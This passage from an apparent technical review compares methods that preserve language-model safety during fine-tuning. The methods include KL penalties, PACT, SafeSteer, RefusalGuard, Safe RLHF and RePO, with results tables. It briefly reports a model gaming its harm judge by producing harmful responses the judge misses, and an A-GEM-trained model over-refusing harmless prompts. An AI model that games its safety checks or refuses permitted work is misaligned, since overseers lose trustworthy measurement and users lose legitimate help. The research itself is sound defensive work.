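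If the tuned model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over the 50 tokens, the term constrains only their probabilities relative to each other. Their combined probability could then fall from 90% to 9% without increasing the term, as long as their relative probabilities stayed the same.

PACT also corrects the reference signal on harmful examples. A reference model is less likely to refuse once it has processed the first half of a harmful answer, so matching it there preserves little safety. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the user's prompt and blends the two sets of scores. The second run gets more weight when the tuned model spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens than the reference model does without the prompt. This weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73 for the opening tokens, then fades, so harmless examples also receive much of the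 correction.

Wang and colleagues compared PACT with three other defences, including AsFT, which limits weight changes that lead away from the aligned model's safety. Each training set again contained 10% harmful examples. The first number in each cell is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's task accuracy and the second is its unsafe rate on HarmBench, both in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | Sentiment (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) |
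| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 56.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| Early-token constraint | 56.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 / 44.5 | 92.6 / 95.0 | 91.1 / 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 / 48.0 | 95.4 / 93.5 | 89.1 / 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

PACT was the safest method on all three tasks and kept nearly all the gain in mathematics. It still left the unsafe rate two to four times as high as before training and lost about a third of the gain on sentiment.

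The comparison that matters most for the argument against a global penalty is between KL on the whole vocabulary and KL on safety tokens. Wang and colleagues added PACT's parts one at a time on AG News:

| KL term | Accuracy | Unsafe rate, StrongREJECT | Unsafe rate, HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| Plus token weights | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
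| Plus reference without the prompt | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Plus fading over positions (full PACT) | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting the KL to safety tokens helped on StrongREJECT, but the four-point drop on HarmBench could easily be chance. The largest gain came from correcting the reference signal. The whole-vocabulary version did not include that correction. Much of PACT's advantage may therefore have little to do with restricting the KL to safety tokens. The whole-vocabulary penalty was too weak on this task but did not block learning, and the table reports only one strength for it.

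The AG News data contained no harmful examples, so ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench rate only slightly, from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0%, but with accuracy of 88.6% instead of 90.9%. A developer with clean data for a simple task might reasonably decide against using PACT.

### SafeSteer: adding refusals without disturbing the rest

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses safety tokens for the reverse problem of making a model safer without harming its other abilities. Its KL term therefore pulls the model towards a safer teacher instead of keeping it close to the original model.

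The method builds the teacher from the model itself. It compares the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing, then adds that direction at one layer. The steered teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests. SafeSteer samples its refusals to harmless prompts and counts which tokens the steering makes much more probable. The 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety tokens. Finally, the unsteered model writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training minimises

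$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S}} p_\theta(v)\ln\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(v)}$$

at each position.

These probabilities are not rescaled over the 50 tokens. When Li and colleagues rescaled them, the unsafe rate fell on three of four models, but average ability fell on all four, by as much as 4.8 points. Without rescaling, the sum is not a true KL divergence, and it is lowest when the model's probability for each safety token is about 37% ($1/e$) of the teacher's. Minimizing the sum therefore does not train the model to copy a teacher that always refuses, which may help the model stay useful.

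The averages below cover seven sets of harmful requests and five tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics and coding:

| Model | Unsafe rate before | After | Ability before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

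The improvement is large for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. The best of five competing methods on Qwen2.5-7B was BFPO, a form of preference training, which reached 3.75% with slightly better average ability, 69.5. On Llama-3.2-3B, MoCAN reached 2.74%, safer than SafeSteer, but its average ability dropped to 57.8.

Applying the term to the whole vocabulary lowered the average mathematics and coding score on every model, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. This supports the claim that a targeted term causes less unwanted change. But the whole-vocabulary term trained the model to match all the token probabilities of a teacher that refuses every request, so the result is weak evidence about a penalty that matches the ordinary reference model.

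A poor choice of tokens can make the model much less safe. When Li and colleagues selected tokens from the unsteered Llama-3-8B's responses, they got mostly paragraph breaks, and training raised the unsafe rate on one test from 1% to 75%. Developers should read the token list before training. The method also needs a model that can already refuse, and nobody has tested it on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

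### RefusalGuard: protecting features instead of tokens

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, apply the same idea to internal features. Their method leaves the original weights frozen and trains small edits to the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers. Before training, it finds a few directions in these vectors that are associated with refusing. If $h$ is a hidden state, $\tilde h$ is the edited version and $P$ keeps only the part along the refusal directions, the loss is

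$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\|P(\tilde h-h)\|^2\big],$$

with the second term averaged over edited positions and summed over layers. Edits in all other directions are free.

The penalty averages over the domain data $\mathcal{D}$, so, like a KL penalty on that data, it doesn't measure changes on other prompts. Each edit is a combination of a few learned directions. If those directions are all orthogonal to the refusal directions, the edit cannot change the protected features on any prompt. A developer could therefore penalise the overlap between the two sets of directions without using any safety prompts, but later layers could still respond differently to the edited state.

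Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmless datasets and compared their method with an ordinary LoRA adapter. The safety figures are for AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions:

| Data | Task accuracy, LoRA | RefusalGuard | Unsafe rate, LoRA | RefusalGuard | Highest harm scores, LoRA | RefusalGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 79.3% | 36.0% | 3.5% | 42% | 24% |
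| Medical questions (MedQA) | 79.2% | 77.5% | 35.0% | 4.0% | 42% | 24% |
| Instructions (OpenOrca) | 82.7% | 80.4% | 37.0% | 4.8% | 44% | 26% |

Measured by the unsafe rate, the method prevents most of the damage and lowers accuracy by about two points. The last two columns are much less reassuring. They show the share of responses that a judge scored at or near the maximum for harm, and a severely harmful response can hardly also be a refusal.

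The same conflict appears in a harsher test, in which the researchers trained on only ten harmful examples. The unsafe rate on AdvBench was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard, yet 21% of RefusalGuard's responses received the highest harm scores. Its average harm score of 1.85, on what appears to be a five-point scale, fits this, because 21% fives and 79% ones would average 1.84. At least one of the safety measurements must be wrong, and RefusalGuard's true benefit could be much smaller than the unsafe rate suggests.

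Varying $\lambda$ shows the penalty's effect more clearly, since the editing method stays the same. The unsafe rate was 41% with no penalty, 12% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% at $\lambda = 0.5$, while utility fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. The trade-off is gradual, so a developer has some room to choose between safety and utility. Asif and Amiri did not compare the method with a KL penalty.

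### What the methods need and where their tests stop

The methods differ most in what the developer has to know before training:

| Method | Needed in advance | Added cost | Tests beyond the protected cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL on alignment prompts | Prompts that cover the behaviour to keep | Both models process an extra batch | Other topics; narrow data gave little protection |
| KL on other domains | Text from many other domains | The same, in every later training run | General questions; no misaligned answers |
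| Early-token constraint | That safety depends on early tokens | Reference probabilities for the training data | Harmful requests, including requests with a trigger |
| PACT | Harmful prompts and the aligned model's base model | Two reference passes per example | Three sets of harmful requests |
| SafeSteer | A refusal direction and 100 harmful prompts | A separate training stage with sampled responses | Seven sets of harmful requests |
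| RefusalGuard | Refusal directions at each edited layer | A small projection, but a special form of fine-tuning | Three sets of harmful requests |

The token and feature methods and their tests all treat refusal as the sign of safety. That suits a developer who is mainly worried about harmful requests, but it is a poor fit for emergent misalignment, because a good answer to someone who says they are bored doesn't contain "cannot" and may not activate the refusal directions. The early-token constraint may also suit reasoning models poorly, since their safety behaviour can extend well beyond the opening tokens.

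A KL term on chosen prompts is more flexible because it preserves whatever the reference model does there, including honest corrections and ordinary kindness. But most of these objectives don't limit changes outside the chosen set. The early-token constraint is a partial exception, because its weak setting of 0.1 still slows change slightly at every later position.

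## Combining a relaxed global penalty with targeted terms

A hybrid scheme weakens the global KL penalty enough to allow the domain shift and adds stronger terms that apply only where safety behaviour appears. The developer then has to choose several penalty weights instead of one. Lagrange multipliers can set most of these weights during training by raising a term's weight when it exceeds its cap and lowering the weight when it is below the cap.

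### The hybrid objective

Let $K_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the average KL from the reference model over the domain data, and $K_{\mathcal{A}}$ the average over a separate set of safety prompts $\mathcal{A}$. Let $H$ be the average harm score that a judge gives to the tuned model's own responses to those safety prompts. With limits $\kappa$ and $d$, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda,\,\mu\,\geq\,0}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \beta K_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda\,(K_{\mathcal{A}}-\kappa) + \mu\,(H-d).$$

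The first term is the ordinary training loss, or the reward with its sign reversed. The penalty strength $\beta$ is small and fixed. After each update to the model, the trainer measures $K_{\mathcal{A}}$ and adjusts its multiplier with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(K_{\mathcal{A}}-\kappa)\big).$$

The multiplier $\mu$ follows the same rule, with $H$ and $d$. A multiplier rises while the model is over its limit and falls towards zero while the model is under it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how exceeding a harm limit gives harm more weight in the next update.

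A hybrid penalty resolves a conflict from the earlier example by using different KL coefficients for contracts and harmful requests. Contracts needed a $\beta$ of about 0.082, but at that value a reward error of 0.5 in favour of complying raised compliance with harmful requests to about 82%. Keeping compliance at 5% requires a coefficient of $0.5/1.65 \approx 0.30$ on those requests.

Giving safety prompts their own average also keeps their rarity from shrinking the penalty. In the earlier example with one safety prompt in a thousand, four more correct answers per 10,000 domain prompts could offset the penalty for the flip to 90% compliance. If the safety term has its own average and a multiplier of 0.1, offsetting the penalty would take 38 more correct answers per 100 domain prompts.

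The right multiplier is hard to predict. If the model could set its responses to each prompt independently, 0.0002 would be enough to bring the effective KL coefficient on safety prompts to 0.30, because averaging those prompts separately already gives them a thousand times more weight. Since the model's parameters are shared across prompts, the multiplier may have to be much larger, which is a good reason to adjust it during training.

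The KL term on safety prompts counts every change in the model's responses, so a model that still refuses but has picked up the domain's style could exceed a strict cap. The harm limit isn't affected by style and lets the model become safer than the reference, but it covers only harm that the judge can detect. It also has to be measured on text the tuned model generates, so a developer doing supervised fine-tuning would need to add a reinforcement-learning step just for this term.

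### Safe RLHF and the limit on average harm

The harm limit comes from *Safe RLHF* by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023). Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as financial crime or self-harm. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model's score is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones.

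Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every possible response, they limited the average cost instead. They update the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Their later rounds used $\alpha = 0.04$. If the multiplier starts at 1 and the average cost stays one point over the limit, the multiplier takes 13 updates to double.

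That could be too slow when safety fails suddenly. In Qi and colleagues' attack on Llama-2, it failed within four training steps. A developer worried about such data should start with a high multiplier and let it fall.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds, which cut the share of responses their annotators labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. The researchers compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. With very low or very high weights, either helpfulness or harmlessness improved at the expense of the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

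In the ideal case, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best solution, so the wide gaps between the seven weights may explain part of the difference. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) also advises against relying on a fixed weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that the adaptive method guarantees the limit only on average, and instead uses a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

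The published formulas for Safe RLHF also link the harm limit to the global penalty. They divide the reward and harm terms by $1+\lambda$ but keep the KL term's weight at $\beta/2$. Relative to reward, the KL penalty per nat is therefore $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 9. A rise in measured harm therefore also tightens the penalty on domain prompts, which a hybrid should avoid.

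### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, a flaw that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model gives a very safe response with a harm score of −10 to one prompt and an unsafe response with a score of 5 to another. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero.

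KL is never negative, so under a KL cap, prompts where the model's behavior is unchanged can dilute a large change elsewhere but can't cancel it. Similarly, under a harm limit whose judge scores each response 0 or 1, harmless responses can dilute harmful ones but can't cancel them.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so a safe response earns no credit however safe it is. The multiplier rises with the average of these positive costs and never falls. The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

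| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

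The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a good example of compensation. The cost model gives its responses an average cost well below zero, yet classifies almost a quarter of them as unsafe.

RePO has a large advantage according to both judges, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the cost, because RePO's multiplier also works differently and the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B was an already published model, not a new run. The cost model's scores are also biased toward RePO because the same model supplied its training signal.

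RePO stops safe responses from cancelling unsafe ones, but it still averages over prompts. A harm that appears on one prompt in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight it would get if it appeared on all of them. The multiplier grows as long as any unsafe responses remain, which eventually gives rare harms more weight. However, Peng and colleagues cap the multiplier to keep training stable.

### A separate cap in the numerical example

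Suppose the company that fine-tunes on contracts now uses the separate cap of 0.0413 nats on safety prompts, which keeps their average compliance at or below 5% and leaves the domain free. But safety prompts cover many kinds of harm. If 1% of them concern animal abuse, the model can flip to 90% compliance on those alone, and the average rises by

$$0.01 \times 3.82 = 0.0382 \text{ nats}.$$

This is under the cap, as long as nothing changes on the other safety prompts. The overall unsafe rate rises only from 1% to 1.89%. In a test with 330 harmful requests, that would be about three extra unsafe responses, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

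The obvious response is to give each category its own cap and multiplier. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* notes that its theory extends to several safety functions at once. A cap of 0.0413 nats on animal abuse would keep compliance there at or below 5%. The same problem then recurs within the category, where a subgroup making up 1% of the prompts could flip to compliance. However, the affected share of all prompts falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million.

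The number of responses a developer can sample limits how fine the categories can be. To show with 95% confidence that compliance in a category is at most 5%, a developer needs 59 sampled responses with none unsafe. For Safe RLHF's 14 categories, that is 826 responses per check. SORRY-Bench, a common safety test, has 44 categories with an average of ten prompts each. Ten prompts would almost certainly reveal a jump in compliance to 90%, but a model with 5% compliance would refuse all ten about 60% of the time.

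A worst-case objective replaces the average over safety prompts with the value for the worst category, so training concentrates on whichever category looks least safe. With small samples, that category is often not the least safe one. If the true compliance rate is 1% in each of 44 categories and the trainer samples ten responses from each, at least one category will have a measured rate of 10% or more almost 99% of the time.

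Limits on individual responses are stricter still, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects them as "brittle". There are options in between. FRPO gives more weight to the worst responses but still counts the others. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF. One requires the harm limit to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. The first addresses sampling error, but the average can still mask harm in a small category. The second seems better suited to that problem.

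### Whether to keep any global term

The best reason to keep a global penalty is that nobody can list every harm in advance. Some unlisted harms would appear in the domain itself. For example, a model might learn to draft contract clauses that quietly disadvantage the client, which a set of harmful requests wouldn't reveal. The global term at least measures changes on contracts. It can also protect other contexts through shared weights, as it did in Kaczér and colleagues' tests of emergent misalignment.

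However, a relaxed penalty gives weak protection wherever the reward is even slightly wrong. If animal abuse is missing from the safety set, the 0.5 reward error at $\beta = 0.082$ still raises compliance there to about 82%, just as it would without the hybrid. The safety terms help there only if their effect spreads from the listed categories. Relaxing the penalty can also undo its protection through shared weights, as it largely did on Kaczér and colleagues' legal data.

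Whether to keep the global term therefore depends on its drawbacks, which are usually small. Under the single-token formula, a penalty of 0.01 has almost no effect on what a fully trained model learns, even where the reference model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10,000. The global term also adds little computation, because the safety term already uses the reference model. With a LoRA adapter, the trainer can get the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off, without storing a second model.

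### How targeted terms fail

A safety set can leave out the contexts that matter, as the earlier experiments on sycophancy and conditional misalignment showed. It can also go out of date during training. Dai and colleagues found that their model handled most of the safety prompts after the first round, so from the second round on they had people attack the model to find new failures. A developer who keeps the same set throughout would learn less and less from it.

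Overfitting is worse with adaptive multipliers. If the model learns to refuse the exact prompts in the safety set, both measurements fall below their limits. The multipliers then fall too, which weakens any protection that had spread to other prompts. To prevent this, the trainer can compute the safety gradients on one set of prompts and adjust the multipliers using another. The final test needs a third set, because the second has already influenced training.

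The model can also overfit to the judge. Safe RLHF's cost models classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. If the model learns to produce a kind of harmful response that the judge misses, it can satisfy the limit without becoming safer.

Finally, a model can satisfy a harm limit by refusing too much. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested A-GEM, a method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with a set of safety data, in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. After training with A-GEM on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it scored 67.6 on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 80.5 after ordinary fine-tuning.

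The KL term can correct this if the safety set includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. If the reference model answers 99% of them and the tuned model refuses 90%, the divergence is at least 3.82 nats, the same as for the flip towards compliance. The harm limit doesn't correct excessive refusal, so a developer who uses it alone has to test for that separately.

### A global penalty that fades during training

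The global penalty can also change over time, or vary with the risk of each example, as Goel and colleagues propose. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a penalty that starts strong and fades to nothing. Subliminal learning happens when a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait that the data don't seem to contain, such as a fondness for owls. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, their standard schedule over three passes through the data is

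$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1, & t \leq \tfrac{1}{3},\\[2pt] \tfrac{3}{2}(1-t), & t > \tfrac{1}{3}. \end{cases}$$

They had models solve GSM8K problems while secretly favouring an animal, then trained a copy of each original model on the solutions. Across five models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the favoured animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and the fading penalty reduced this increase to 0.9 points. GSM8K accuracy rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with the penalty. The penalty worked less well for Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy gain shrank by seven points.

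A second experiment compared schedules. A teacher model solved the problems in French, and the researchers measured how often the student answered English questions in French:

| KL penalty | French answers, average during training | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Strong, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
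| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Removing the penalty after the first pass kept most of the accuracy that a constant penalty lost, and French answers stayed rare. The researchers conclude that early regularisation works best. The evidence is less clear for suppressing French than for accuracy, because the French column averages over all of training. It includes French answers given before a late penalty began, whereas a developer cares about the finished model. The rising schedule suppressed French as well as any other schedule.

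These results may not carry over to safety. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment but couldn't do so reliably, and they say their work gives no insight into such traits. Once the penalty has faded, the objective also no longer favours the reference model, the same weakness that appeared when Soligo and colleagues removed their KL term. A hybrid could fade out the global term but keep the safety terms until the end of training.

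### Simple baselines

A hybrid should also do better than careful ordinary training. Kim and colleagues argue that much of the safety loss in earlier studies came from poor training settings. By changing the learning rate, batch size, number of batches per update and number of passes, they cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe rate after training on Dolly from 15.96% to 4.62%. A response counted as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase. Their other comparisons include a penalty on how far the weights move and training that mixes in safety data. Each cell gives the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, followed by the unsafe rate:

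| Method | Safety data | Dolly | Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.46 / 16.0% | 4.98 / 18.5% |
| Best settings | No | 4.89 / 4.6% | 4.67 / 8.1% |
| Moving average of weights | No | 4.33 / 2.7% | 5.38 / 3.1% |
| Penalty on weight changes | No | 3.81 / 14.4% | 4.13 / 18.5% |
| Mixed-in safety data | Yes | 4.30 / 4.8% | 4.97 / 9.8% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 3.81 / 0.6% | 4.16 / 2.3% |

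Good settings alone gave slightly lower unsafe rates on both datasets than mixing in safety data did. A hybrid that beat only the first row could have done so because of a lower learning rate.

The moving average is a stronger baseline. At each step it blends the newest weights with the previous average, and Kim and colleagues say this retains the original model's safety. By their formula, with the best setting of 0.25, the starting weights' share of the average falls by three quarters at every step. The benefit therefore probably comes from smoother updates rather than a lasting pull towards the original model.

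Other methods could still reduce unsafe responses beyond what better settings achieve. With the best settings, Qwen2.5-3B still gave unsafe responses to 13% of plain harmful requests and Phi-3 to 18%. Llama-2's unsafe rate on jailbreak prompts fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The choice of training data also matters when testing a hybrid. Fine-tuning on samples of Orca, another instruction dataset, left unsafe rates at 0.2% or less with no defence, so a hybrid tested only on such data would look safe even if it added no protection.

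### Comparing safety at equal task performance

Any penalty, if strong enough, can preserve safety by preventing the model from learning. The tuned model is then the same as the reference model, with the same unsafe rate and no improvement on the task. Comparisons are therefore fair only between models that perform the task about equally well.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how much this can matter. They fine-tuned four models with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. For Safe LoRA they reported both the safest checkpoint and the most accurate one. Each cell gives task accuracy followed by the unsafe rate on 1,840 safety prompts, in percent:

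| Model and data | Before training | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

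On GSM8K, Safe LoRA's safest Llama checkpoint had learned very little mathematics, but the most accurate one was nearly as safe, so Safe LoRA was an improvement there. On science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoints were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA's.

Comparing models after the same number of passes doesn't solve the problem, because the unsafe rate generally rose in the first one or two passes and fell later. The choice of safety test can also reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

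The measured safety benefit of a KL term on safety prompts can also be misleading. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. After such training, Qwen3-4B had a measured unsafe rate of 48.7%. A KL term that restored normal sentences would lower this figure even if the model had never given any harmful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of coherence alongside safety.

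A direct test of the hybrid would compare a global penalty alone, targeted terms alone and the two together. Kim and colleagues tested a global penalty on the weights and, separately, mixed-in safety data, but their comparison did not include a run with both. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments came closer to this test. A mild KL penalty combined with pretraining data worked better than a strong penalty alone, but the comparison measured reading comprehension, not safety.

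To compare the versions on safety, a developer would need to train each one at a range of strengths, with good training settings, and compare unsafe rates at the same task score. The test should also include categories of harm that are missing from the safety set, because results there would best show whether the global term helps.
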